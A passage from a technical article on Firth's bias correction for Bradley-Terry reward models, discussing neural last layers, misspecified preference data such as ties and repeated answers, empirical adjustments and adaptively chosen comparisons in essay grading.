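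The shrinkage is predictable, though. Sterzinger and Kosmidis proved that, with normally distributed features and no intercept, the estimates centre on μ times the true weights, where μ comes from three equations similar to those of Sur and Candès. Dividing by μ restored the right scale throughout their grid, including regions where the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The theorem assumes that the equations have a suitable solution and that the estimates stay bounded. Sterzinger and Kosmidis found solutions numerically in every setting they examined but did not prove that they always exist.

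Like the other rescaling methods, this one requires an estimate of γ. It changes only the scale of the reward, so developers can skip it if they need only a ranking, but not if they train a policy against the reward.

### Correcting the last layer or every weight

Most reward models are neural networks. A developer can apply the correction to the final linear layer or try to apply it to the whole network, which is a very different task.

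If the developer freezes the network and fits only the last layer, everything above applies. With 4,096 features, the Fisher information has about 17 million entries and takes up about 130 megabytes. With 10,000 comparisons, each round of the algorithm needs roughly 240 billion multiplications, which take seconds on current hardware. With fewer comparisons than features, the correction is equivalent to label smoothing, so the developer doesn't need to compute the matrix. A developer who wants the correction to do more than smooth the labels has to reduce the hidden state to far fewer features than there are comparisons.

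The features must also come from data other than the comparisons used to fit the last layer, because Firth's derivation treats the x_i as fixed and not dependent on the labels. If a developer trains the whole network on the comparisons and then refits the last layer to the same comparisons with the correction, the hidden states already contain information about the labels. They may separate the data almost perfectly, and the last layer's leverages do not reflect the flexibility used in fitting the earlier layers. Barreto and colleagues avoid this problem for new users by first learning the features from other raters. Within a single dataset, one could train the features on some of the comparisons and fit the last layer on the rest.

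Correcting every weight has a more basic problem, which is the size of the Fisher information matrix. Let g_i be the gradient of the margin in comparison i with respect to all the weights of the network. The Fisher information is then Σ v_i g_i g_iᵀ, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights. The smaller n × n matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues, but 1,000 comparisons still require 1,000 gradients of a billion numbers each. Storing these gradients would take about four terabytes, and they change at every training step.

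Suppose a developer paid that price. If the gradients are linearly independent and form the rows of a matrix G, the penalty is

½ Σ log v_i + ½ log det(G Gᵀ).

The first part is label smoothing, as before. In a linear model G equals X, so the second part is constant. In a deep network G changes with the weights, and the second part favors weights for which the margins of different comparisons respond to training strongly and in distinct ways. This preference has no evident connection with bias. Ghaffari and colleagues also note that the log-determinant differs from label smoothing in deep networks, but they do not compute the difference.

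Nor would the full penalty be Firth's correction. In a deep network, minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood is

Σ v_i g_i g_iᵀ − Σ (y_i − q_i) H_i,

where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. The labels appear in the second sum, so Firth's adjustment has an extra term, as it does for the probit model. And it is unclear what the adjustment would correct. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the individual weights but not a single reward, so the bias of one weight has no meaning. Only the bias of the margins does. For these reasons the last layer is the only part of a neural reward model for which Firth's correction has a clear interpretation.

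### The few-shot image experiments

The best-known use of Firth's correction with neural features is Ghaffari and colleagues' work on few-shot classification, in which a system learns new image categories from a handful of examples each. They trained networks on one set of image classes, froze them, and fitted a small classifier to the networks' features for images from new classes, using 1 to 25 examples per class. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on other images from the new classes.

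Since the features usually outnumbered the examples, the paper used the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. With several classes, the penalty derived above pulls each predicted distribution towards equal probabilities for all classes, and the paper acknowledges that this has the same form as the original version of label smoothing. The experiments therefore test label smoothing on frozen features.

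The paper reports typical accuracy gains of 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, and up to 3 points in tasks with many classes. The main comparison used 16 classes from the mini-ImageNet dataset and five networks of different depths. For one 50-layer network, accuracy rose from 7.51 to 7.52 per cent with one example per class, and from 8.44 to 10.71 per cent with 25 examples per class. Random guessing would give 6.25 per cent, so the network's features, which the researchers had deliberately left weak, were of little use with or without the penalty.

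Stronger features give a more informative test. With 20 mini-ImageNet classes, a better network and a classifier based on cosine similarity, the penalty raised accuracy from 37.56 to 37.76 per cent with one example per class, from 58.35 to 59.52 with five and from 66.06 to 67.12 with ten. These gains are small, but they are real, because each figure averages thousands of matched trials in which the penalised and unpenalised classifiers shared the same random choices.

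Ghaffari and colleagues attribute them to the removal of small-sample bias. Their own results give several reasons to doubt this.

The leading bias falls as 1/n, so a correction for it should help most when examples are fewest. In the main comparison, however, the gains mostly grew with the number of examples, from almost nothing at one per class to between 0.25 and 2.27 points at 25. Training time may explain part of this pattern. Every classifier trained for 400 passes through its data in batches of ten, or about 800 steps with one example per class and 16,000 with 25. On separable data the weights keep growing as training continues, so the unpenalised classifiers with more examples had longer to become overconfident. Another set of experiments, on ten classes from a different dataset, gave mixed results. The gain fell from 0.63 points with one example per class to 0.33 with five, as expected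 from the 1/n bias, but with 750 artificial examples added per class it rose from 0.05 to 0.42.

The researchers also tuned the strength of the penalty, which Firth's correction fixes. In the paper's notation, the correction sets the multiplier λ to half the number of classes, or 8 for 16 classes. The researchers instead tried 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and kept the value that worked best on a separate set of validation classes. This is sound practice for improving accuracy, but with 16 classes, only a value of 8 matches Firth's correction. Because the list includes 0, tuning could also turn the penalty off where it did harm, which may be why the paper found no case in which it hurt.

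Accuracy is a poor measure of bias. The leading bias mostly inflates all the weights together, and removing that inflation would not change accuracy. The accuracy gains must come from changes in the relative sizes of the weights, but the paper did not compare any classifier's weights with true values. It measured bias directly only in a simulation of coin tosses.

The comparisons with other penalties are more useful. In the main comparison, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, tuned over eight values up to 1,000, barely improved accuracy, so evidently not every kind of shrinkage was enough. Ghaffari and colleagues also report that their penalty beat label smoothing, but they tested it against two variants of label smoothing. One of these, the confidence penalty, measures the distance from equal probabilities in the opposite direction. In a test with a three-layer classifier and 15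 examples per class, it gained 0.57 points, against 1.00 for the uniform penalty. The uniform penalty is not the Jeffreys penalty for a classifier of that depth either, because the gradients change during training.

The other variant pulls predictions towards the class frequencies in the training data. On unbalanced data it did worse than the uniform penalty, which the researchers take as evidence that the uniform penalty helps by reducing bias and not by acting as a prior belief about the classes. But every mini-ImageNet class has 600 images. If the test images were spread evenly across classes, the uniform penalty's pull towards equal probabilities would match the test set better for reasons unrelated to bias.

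The number of classes may matter most when applying these results to preferences. On the tiered-ImageNet dataset with ten examples per class, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.21 points with five classes, 1.16 with 20 and 3.25 with 150. A comparison between two responses has only two outcomes, so the penalty might improve a reward model's accuracy by even less than it did with five classes.

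## What the correction does when the preference model is wrong

When no weights reproduce the true preference probabilities, Firth's correction can bring the average estimate closer to the best-fitting weights, but it cannot make those weights match people's preferences any better. It may not even bring the average estimate closer, because its formula uses the label variance implied by the preference model. The correction is too weak when real labels vary more than the model implies and too strong when they vary less.

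### The reward that unlimited data would give

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model is exact only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in each compared pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. No three numbers satisfy this if A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C each 80 per cent of the time. The odds are then 4 to 1 in every pair, but under the model the first two pairs would imply odds of 16 to 1 between A and C.

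With a very large and equal number of comparisons for each pair, maximum likelihood gives margins of 0.97 for A−B, 0.97 for B−C and 1.94 for A−C, whereas the true log-odds are 1.39 for all three. Pukdee and colleagues measure the distance from the true probabilities by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The best-fitting margins therefore depend on how often the developer asks people to compare each pair. If preferences stay the same but A is compared with C ten times as often as each other pair is compared, the best-fitting margin for A−B falls from 0.97 to 0.73.

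Small-sample bias is minor compared with the error from misspecification. With 20 comparisons of each pair, κ is 2/60, so maximum likelihood inflates the margins by roughly 3 per cent, or 0.03 for A−B, whereas the best-fitting margin for A−B is 0.42 below the true log-odds.

"Best-fitting" also depends on the criterion. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines Bradley-Terry scores by an unweighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. In the example, this fit gives 0.92 for A−B, however often the developer compares each pair. Firth's correction moves the average estimate towards the maximum likelihood target rather than the least-squares one.

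Developers can make the Bradley-Terry model hold by design. Pukdee and colleagues show that it is exact if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, such as a good and a bad text generator. The reward is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce the response. This reward may be only weakly related to how strongly people would prefer the response.

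### An accurate estimate of the wrong quantity

A preference model can fit perfectly and still give a reward that nobody wanted. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content.

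Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose one unit of value from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain ten. Showing it gains users 1.2 units on average. But a comparison records only which response a user prefers, not by how much, so 80 per cent of answers favour leaving the information out. As comparisons accumulate, the fitted margin in favour of leaving it out approaches log 4, or about 1.386. If 20 randomly chosen users answer once each, the number who favour leaving it out is exactly binomial, and Firth's corrected margin averages 1.389. The correction removes almost all of the small-sample bias, but the reward still favours the worse policy.

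With many responses, the same loss of information determines the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often and each response has its own score, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The likelihood equation makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by actual wins. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would approach the average utility instead, but people would have to provide those ratings.

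Maximum likelihood makes predicted wins match actual wins even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, and Firth's correction removes this match. In *Bias reduction in g-computation for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials*, Zhang, Liu and Chu (2025) simulated trials with 60 to 180 patients and true outcome rates of 25 and 60 per cent. Predictions from a Firth-corrected model gave confidence intervals with better coverage than maximum likelihood did, but they underestimated the treatment effect. For average win rates, the raw counts are likewise a better source than the corrected rewards.

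### Labels that vary more or less than the model implies

For one pair, the leading bias is half the curvature of the log-odds function f times the variance of the observed share of wins. That variance is q(1 − q)/n if the n answers are independent and each favours A with probability q. Suppose it is φ times as large, where φ is a single number unrelated to the feature list φ(A). The leading bias becomes

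½ f″(q) · φ q(1 − q)/n = φ (q − ½) / (n q(1 − q)).

Firth's correction subtracts (q − ½)/(n q(1 − q)) whatever the value of φ. With q = 0.8, n = 30 and φ = 3, the maximum likelihood margin is 0.19 too high on average, and the correction removes only 0.06 of that.

This value of φ arises if ten people each judge the pair three times and always repeat their first answer, so the file has 30 rows but only ten independent answers. An exact calculation gives an average corrected margin of 1.59, which is 0.21 too high. The leading formula predicts an error of 0.13, but ten answers are too few for it to be accurate. If the developer keeps one row per person, the corrected margin averages 1.375, close to the true 1.386.

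People are usually less consistent than that. Let each person have their own probability of choosing A, and let ρ be the correlation between two answers from the same person. If a repeat of the study would recruit new people, each giving m answers, then

φ = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With six people answering five times each and ρ = 0.5, φ is again 3. If a repeat of the data collection would use the same people, φ = 1 − ρ, because differences between them no longer add variation.

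With a fixed panel of experts, by contrast, Firth's correction can introduce bias. Suppose 24 of 30 experts always prefer A, the other six always prefer B, and the developer wants a reward for this panel. Every repeat of the study gives the same data, so φ = 0 and maximum likelihood returns log 4 = 1.39 each time, without bias. Firth's correction changes this to log(24.5/6.5) = 1.33, an error of 0.06.

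A less settled panel gives a similar result. If the 24 choose A with probability 0.95 and the six with probability 0.2, the share is still 80 per cent on average, but φ = 0.44. The maximum-likelihood margin is then 0.03 too high and the corrected margin 0.04 too low. To leading order, the correction reduces the size of the bias only when φ exceeds one half. The value of φ depends on whom the reward is for. If the 30 experts are a random sample and the reward is for all experts, one answer from each gives φ = 1, and the correction is the right size.

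The usual standard error is also too small by a factor of √φ. In the example, where φ = 3, it should be 0.79 instead of 0.46. Ignoring the repeated answers therefore distorts the confidence interval more than the margin.

Zhang and colleagues give the general formulas for independent observations. Let B be the average information per comparison and M the average of (y_i − q_i)² x_i x_iᵀ, both at the best-fitting weights. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the leading biases are

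- maximum likelihood: ½ B⁻¹ ∇ trace(B⁻¹M) / n
- Firth's correction: ½ B⁻¹ { ∇ trace(B⁻¹M) + ∇ log det B } / n.

The two gradients in the second line cancel when the model is correct, but generally not otherwise. They can fail to cancel even when the labels are independent. If the true probability for comparison i is p_i and the best-fitting model gives q_i, the expected squared residual is q_i(1 − q_i) + (p_i − q_i)(1 − 2q_i), but the model implies only the first term.

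A correction based on the wrong model can increase bias. Kosmidis and Lunardon simulated series of 50 values in which each value depended on the one before, with a true coefficient of 0.5. Least squares underestimated the coefficient by 0.019. A Firth-type correction that assumed normally distributed noise cut the error to 0.003 when the noise was normal. When the data followed an asymmetric Laplace distribution, the same correction gave an error of −0.125, more than six times that of least squares. With 800 values, its error was still −0.027, compared with −0.001 for least squares.

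Firth's correction for one pair cannot fail that badly, because at worst, when φ = 0, it creates a bias as large as the one it was designed to remove. Kosmidis and Lunardon also cite a study in which an incorrect bias formula caused similar problems. That study estimated log-odds from repeated measurements, a setting much closer to preference labels.

### Repeated answers, disagreement, ties and missing features

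Preference data can depart from the model in ways that change the variance of the labels, the target, or both. A person who repeats a remembered answer changes only the variance, while breaking ties at random or dropping them changes only the target. Missing features and disagreement between annotators change the target, and they also change the variance unless each label comes from a newly drawn pair or person.

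Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility Functions*, assume that a person who sees the same pair again answers independently each time. This assumption fails if the person remembers their first answer. The simplest remedy is to keep only that first answer, or to replace the repeated pair with a new one when designing the questionnaire.

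**Disagreement.** *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that the standard model treats all annotators as identical. One alternative it tests multiplies the margin by a reliability factor for each annotator. Suppose A's margin over B is 1.39, and the reliability factor is 1.5 for half the annotators and 0.5 for the rest. The first group chooses A 89 per cent of the time and the second 67 per cent. The pooled share is 78 per cent, so as comparisons accumulate the fitted margin approaches log 3.5 = 1.25 instead of 1.39.

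When a reward is fitted to answers pooled from many people, differences between them add no extra variance if each person answers only once. But if people answer many times, each person's answers are correlated, even across different pairs, because someone who values brevity more than average will repeatedly favour the shorter response. In a reward fitted to one person, that taste is part of what the developer wants to estimate.

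A developer can also fit a mixed-effects model, which gives each annotator their own deviation from a common set of weights. Benussi and colleagues point to a penalty that Sterzinger and Kosmidis developed in 2023 to keep estimates finite in such models. A mixed-effects model also changes the target of estimation, because the common weights describe a typical annotator rather than the pooled answers.

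**Ties.** People often see no difference between two responses, but many preference datasets force a choice. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse a model from 1967 in which a parameter t ≥ 1 controls how often people are indifferent. For a true margin Δ, the probability that A wins is σ(Δ − log t) and the probability that B wins is σ(−Δ − log t). The rest are ties. If people who are forced to choose pick at random, the fitted margin approaches

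Δ + log [ (2t + (1 + t²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + t² + 2t e^(−Δ)) ].

Suppose that ties follow the Rao–Kupper model, where a larger t makes ties more common, and that annotators who see a tie must pick a response at random. The random picks pull the margin from its true value Δ towards zero, by at most log((1 + t²)/(2t)). For example, with t = 2 and Δ = 1.39, annotators prefer A in 67 per cent of comparisons, prefer B in 11 per cent and see a tie in 22 per cent. Picking at random in the ties reduces the margin from 1.39 to 1.25.

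Dropping the ties has the opposite effect. The remaining odds are 6 to 1, which gives a margin of 1.79. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a related problem in ranking language models by the questions they solve. If a model wins only when it solves a question that the other fails, the Bradley-Terry scores estimate something other than accuracy and may rank the models differently. Suppose one model solves 60 per cent of questions and another 50 per cent. If their successes are independent, the margin is log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. If the accuracies stay the same but only 1 per cent of questions are solved by the weaker model alone, the margin is log(0.11/0.01) = 2.40.

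Some developers record a tie as half a win and half a loss. This gives the fit the same target as picking the winner at random, but the labels vary less, so Firth's correction is too strong. Offering people a tie option and fitting a model that includes ties avoids this distortion. Liu, Ge and Zhu tested such a model on a preference dataset in which language models, rather than people, had labelled the ties. Systems trained with it consistently did better than those trained with the standard model. The tie model, which dates from 1967, belongs to the cumulative link family, for which Kosmidis worked out Firth's adjustment in 2012.

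**Missing features.** Suppose the recorded features give A a margin of 1.39 over B, and an unrecorded feature adds 1.39 in half of the comparisons and subtracts 1.39 in the other half. A then wins 94 per cent of the first half and 50 per cent of the second, or 72 per cent overall, so the fitted margin approaches 0.95. This is the right log-odds for a developer who can't observe the missing feature, but it understates the effect of the recorded features. If the missing feature tends to accompany a recorded one, as accuracy might accompany length, the weight on the recorded feature also includes part of the missing feature's effect.

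A missing feature also makes several labels on the same pair alike, because it has the same value each time. Asking five people about each pair therefore gives φ = 2.0 in this example. The table applies the formulas for φ to all these cases:

| Cause | How the developer collects or records labels | Margin with unlimited data (1.39 without the problem) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answers | Three identical answers from each new person | 1.39 | 3.0 |
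| Unequal reliability | One answer from each new person | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Unequal reliability | Ten answers from each new person | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Unequal reliability | Fixed panel | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| Ties | Random choice | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Ties | Half a win and half a loss | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| Ties | Dropped | 1.79 | 1.0 |
| Missing feature | One label on each new pair | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Missing feature | Five labels on each new pair | 0.95 | 2.0 |
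| Missing feature | Fixed set of pairs | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Most of these problems shrink the margin, as Firth's correction does. Maximum likelihood inflates the margin when comparisons are few, which can offset the shrinkage and by chance bring its estimate closer to the true margin than the corrected one. This offset disappears as data accumulate, so it doesn't justify leaving the bias uncorrected.

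### An adjustment estimated from the labels

Kosmidis and Lunardon developed a correction that estimates the variance from the data instead of taking it from the model. It uses two matrices. For a logistic model, j is the Fisher information, Σ v_i x_i x_iᵀ. To form e, the developer sorts the comparisons into groups that are independent of one another, such as one group per annotator, and adds up the score contributions within each group:

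ψ_g = Σ (y_i − q_i) x_i over the comparisons in group g, and e = Σ ψ_g ψ_gᵀ over the groups.

The corrected weights maximise

ℓ(θ) − ½ trace(j⁻¹e).

Suppose again that ten people answer three times each without changing their minds, and eight of them prefer A. At the maximum likelihood margin of 1.39, j is 4.8. Each of the eight contributes (3 − 2.4)² to e and each of the other two contributes (0 − 2.4)², so e is 14.4. The trace is therefore 3, which equals φ. Maximising the penalised likelihood gives a margin of 1.25, and a quicker version that takes one step from the maximum likelihood estimate gives 1.20. Firth's correction gives 1.33 on all 30 rows and 1.22 if the developer keeps one row per person.

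The method finds dependence only within the groups the developer specifies. If each row forms its own group, e is also 4.8, because the squared residuals for one pair always average q(1 − q) at the maximum likelihood estimate. The trace is then 1, and the single step adjusts no more than Firth's correction would.

The Takeuchi information criterion, which compares models that may all be wrong, subtracts the same trace from the log-likelihood. Kosmidis and Lunardon point out that bias reduction subtracts half of it. When the model is correct and the labels are independent, the trace is close to the number of weights d, which is the penalty in the Akaike criterion. The ratio trace(j⁻¹e)/d can therefore serve as a rough average of φ. A value near 1 suggests that Firth's correction is about the right size, and a value of 3 suggests that it is much too weak.

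This adjustment assumes that information accumulates from independent groups and that each group's ψ_g averages zero at the best-fitting weights. The second assumption holds if the developer draws people or pairs at random, but it fails for a fixed panel whose members disagree. For the 30 experts with settled opinions, e equals j at the maximum likelihood estimate, so the single-step version lowers the margin by 0.06 even though the true bias is zero. The proof also needs smooth score equations and an invertible information matrix, and it concerns large samples with a fixed number of weights. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers creates dependence across comparisons that grouping by annotator does not capture.

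The penalty also does not guarantee finite estimates. If A wins all its comparisons with B, trace(j⁻¹e) equals e^(−θ), which falls to zero as the margin θ grows, so the log-likelihood and the penalty both push the estimated margin to infinity. Kosmidis and Lunardon solve this by adding a small multiple of the log-determinant that Firth's correction uses, (1/N) log det I(θ), where N is either the number of comparisons or its square root. The added term keeps every estimate finite and is too small in large samples to bring back the leading bias.

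The choice of N matters in small samples. If A wins five out of five, the margin is 3.35 with N = 5 and 2.59 with N = √5, compared with 2.40 under Firth's correction. Li and Xu point out more generally that, when the data are separated, the penalty mainly determines the size of the estimate in the direction where it would otherwise be infinite. A finite estimate in that direction is therefore little evidence of how strongly people prefer A.

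When the model is correct, the empirical adjustment performs almost as well as Firth's correction. Kosmidis and Lunardon compared the two in a probit model with five weights and 100 to 300 observations. The empirical adjustment tended to have slightly larger bias and mean squared error, but the differences soon disappeared as the sample grew.

Their test on grouped yes-or-no data is closer to preference labels from several annotators. They fitted a seven-parameter model to a malaria survey of 321 children in 11 Gambian villages, allowing children in the same village to affect one another's results. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the fitted model. Nominal 95 per cent bootstrap intervals covered the true values 81 to 95 per cent of the time without the adjustment and 89 to 95 per cent with it, depending on the parameter. In a smaller sample of eight villages, two of the unadjusted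 estimates were infinite, though the software printed −11.43 and 12.24. The adjusted estimates were −2.60 and 3.24.

A reward model may have fewer groups than this. On one pair with k equally large groups, e is on average too small by a fraction of about 1/k, which is 10 per cent with ten annotators. With one annotator and one group, ψ_g is the whole score, which is zero at the maximum likelihood estimate, so e is also zero and the method makes no adjustment. For a single user, such as one of Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers, who each gave 15 answers, the developer must therefore use smaller groups, such as separate sessions or separate pairs, and assume that answers in different groups are independent.

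## Comparisons chosen adaptively

Firth's derivation assumes that the compared pairs are fixed before anyone answers. Many labelling schemes break this assumption by using earlier answers to choose the next pair. Adaptive selection gets more information from each label but introduces a bias that Firth's correction does not remove. In one study of school essays, the corrected scores were almost three times as spread out when software chose the pairs adaptively as when it chose them at random.

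Adaptive selection is attractive because labels are expensive and some provide far more information than others. For the same feature difference, one comparison between evenly matched responses provides as much information as about 13 comparisons in which one response has a 98 per cent chance of winning. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

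### Picking pairs by the determinant

A popular rule, called D-optimal selection, holds the weights at their current estimate and picks the pairs that give the Fisher information the largest determinant. This makes the joint confidence region for the weights as small as possible. The Jeffreys penalty uses the same determinant, but holds the pairs fixed and varies the weights.

Finding the best set of pairs is a hard combinatorial problem, so developers often add one pair at a time. Adding a pair with feature difference x multiplies the determinant of the information matrix I by 1 + v xᵀI⁻¹x, and the greedy method picks the pair with the largest factor. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns once a multiple of the identity matrix is added to I, so the greedy set reaches at least 63 per cent of the logarithm's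 best achievable value.

Take the earlier example in which A beat B in all four comparisons and B beat C in three of four. Firth's margins were 2.20 and 0.85, which give these options for the ninth comparison:

| Next pair | Predicted chance that the first wins | Growth in the information determinant | Growth if the rule ignores the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| B–C | 70% | 25% | 25% |
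| A–C | 95% | 17% | 50% |

The determinant rule gives the first two pairs the same score. A rule that uses only the features and maximises the determinant of XᵀX selects A–C, because nobody has compared that pair. Entropy sampling, which selects the pair with the most uncertain outcome, selects B–C. The third column could not be computed from the maximum likelihood fit, because its infinite margin for A–B makes the determinant zero. The corrected weights may therefore be useful for selecting pairs even where they are biased as final estimates, although no one seems to have tested this.

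By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, every comparison in a perfectly D-optimal set has the same leverage, d/n, at the weights used to choose the set. At those weights, Firth's correction therefore adds the same amount to each comparison, which makes it identical to uniform label smoothing instead of only approximately equal to it.

Shen, Sun and Ton tested D-optimal selection on reward models for responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They applied it to the last layer of a small neural network, retrained the whole network after each batch of 125 to 1,000 labels, and used existing reward models in place of human annotators. D-optimal selection and a variant that also counts past comparisons did better than six alternatives, and small batches worked best. The researchers measured success by rank correlation and the quality of the best response out of 500. Neither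 measure depends on the scale of the rewards, so the experiments could not have detected inflation.

Other results are less favourable to adaptive selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on policies of up to 7 billion parameters, trained directly on preferences. The selection rule chose prompts by entropy, then pairs by the difference in implied reward. It gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle, though it did prevent some training collapses in one weak model. The paper tested only this rule, so its result is not direct evidence against selecting by the determinant.

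Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, raise another objection to the determinant, that it rewards precision even about pairs whose winner is already clear. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest confidence width minus estimated margin, which favours uncertain pairs that are close to a tie. In an example with d independent weights, all equal to 1 except for one small weight ε, a standard design rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every sign right, and theirs needs about d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. However, their rule targets the sign of each margin, and a policy trained on the reward also depends on the margin's size.

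### The same likelihood, a different bias

Adaptive selection does not change the formula for the likelihood. The probability of the whole record, pairs and answers together, is

∏ P(y_t | x_t; θ) × ∏ P(x_t | earlier pairs and answers).

If the rule for choosing pairs uses only recorded information, the second product does not contain θ and so does not affect the maximisation over θ. Two developers with identical data therefore get identical weights, even if one chose the pairs at random and the other adaptively. The theorem that Firth's estimates are finite also still holds, because its proof takes the pairs as given.

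But bias is an average over datasets, and the selection rule changes how often each dataset occurs. Suppose a developer asks five people about one pair, stops if they all agree, and otherwise asks five more. As before, A's true margin is 1.39, and Firth's estimate averages 1.28 with five answers and 1.375 with ten. Under the stopping rule it averages 1.49, higher than either. When A wins all five comparisons, the estimate is 2.40, and the developer never collects the further answers that would usually have lowered it.

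In the general formula for Firth's adjustment, the term Q_t dropped out for the logistic model because the curvature J did not depend on the labels. Under adaptive selection, J does depend on them, because the labels determine which comparisons take place, so Q_t no longer drops out. In the stopping example, the full formula gives an adjustment of −0.50 at the true margin, but the usual Jeffreys penalty gives only −0.30.

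Hamilton and Tawn describe the problem as a gap between observed and expected information. Software computes the information from the comparisons that happened, while the theory requires an average over all the comparisons the rule could have produced. They suggest that a good approximation to the expected information might make Firth's method work. But inserting it into the Jeffreys penalty would not be enough. In the stopping example, doing so gives −0.40, which makes up only half the shortfall.

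### Four penalties under Swiss pairing

Hamilton and Tawn measured this bias in their simulations of essay grading, which had 100 items. The true scores had a standard deviation of 2 and followed a normal, two-peaked or skewed distribution. Each item took part in one comparison in each of 20 rounds, which gives 1,000 comparisons for 99 estimable scores, so κ is about 0.1.

One schedule paired the items at random. The other used the Swiss system familiar from chess tournaments, which draws the first round at random and then pairs items with similar numbers of wins. For each of the six combinations of distribution and schedule, Hamilton and Tawn simulated 1,000 assessments and fitted the scores with four penalties:

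| Penalty | What it changes | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Firth | Adds h_i/2 of a win and of a loss to each comparison that took place | None |
| ε-adjustment | Adds ε(1 − 2w/m) to the wins of an item that won w of its m comparisons | ε = 0.3 |
| Dummy item | Adds c₀ wins and c₀ losses for each item against an imaginary item of score zero | c₀ = 0.25 |
| α-adjustment | Adds α/(K − 1) of a win in each direction between every two of the K items | α = 0.3 |

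The ε-adjustment appears to be the most common in practice, because No More Marking, a widely used marking platform, uses software that applies it by default.

All four penalties kept the bias small with random pairing, but with Swiss pairing they all placed strong items too high and weak items too low. The α-adjustment did much better than the others. Only its scores had a standard deviation close to the true value of 2, and its remaining errors were confined to a few items at the extremes.

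The reason is that the penalties act in different places. Firth's correction adjusts a comparison in proportion to h_i(½ − q_i), which is almost zero when the two items are evenly matched. A Swiss schedule consists largely of such comparisons, so the correction has little effect on the distance between the top and bottom of the scale. The ε-adjustment fails for a similar reason. When opponents are well matched, even the best items win only a little over half their contests, so 1 − 2w/m is small. The α-adjustment adds fractional results between the strongest and weakest items, whether or not they ever met. It adds only 30 artificial comparisons, compared with 99 for Firth's correction, but some of them are upsets that are very improbable under the fitted scores.

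Hamilton and Tawn offer a different explanation, using a pseudo-likelihood that includes the probability of each pairing given the true scores. The Swiss system tends to pair items of similar strength, and the α-adjustment also gives more weight to scores that place the items close together. In their simulations, the pattern of pairings closely resembled that of the α-adjustment and was much less like that of the dummy item. They present this resemblance as suggestive, and it does not determine the value of α.

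### What happened with real essays

Adaptive marking already had a reputation for seeming more reliable than it was. Its usual reliability statistic is the share of the variation in estimated scores that does not come from estimation error, so it can be too high when the scores are too spread out. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that the statistic could exceed 0.8 even when the judgements were random.

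Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then ran the experiment with real examiners. Eighteen examiners judged 150 English essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay, and the reliability was 0.97. When almost all of the same examiners compared nearly every pair among 20 of the essays, the reliability was 0.82. Sixteen other examiners judged the 150 essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay, and the reliability was 0.70. Yet the scores from random pairs agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks than the scores from adaptive pairs did.

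Hamilton and Tawn refitted these data with each penalty and calculated the standard deviation of the scores:

| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | infinite | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment, 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item, 0.25 | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

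Every penalty gave a spread between 1.24 and 1.45 on the pooled data, which contained about 31 comparisons per essay. Firth's correction gave 1.39 on random pairs, within that range, but 4.02 on adaptive pairs, only slightly below the unpenalised 4.60. For two essays one standard deviation apart, a margin of 1.40 means the better one wins 80 per cent of the time, and a margin of 4.02 means it wins 98 per cent of the time.

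The pooled figures are an imperfect benchmark, because they include the adaptive comparisons and mix two groups of judges, but they are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of three. Matching the pooled figures on adaptive pairs required α = 0.5, which shrank the scores too much on random pairs, so no single value suited both schedules. Hamilton and Tawn also treated the pooled scores of the 20 essays with the most comparisons, about 45 each, as close to the truth. The α-adjustment came nearest to these scores when fitted to the adaptive data alone.

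Hamilton and Tawn report that such results led one marking company to make its scheduling less adaptive and No More Marking to stop investigating an adaptive scheme of its own.

### Estimating the bias by rerunning the rule

Since the bias depends on the selection rule, Hamilton and Tawn estimate it by simulating that rule:

1. Fit the scores with any of the penalties.
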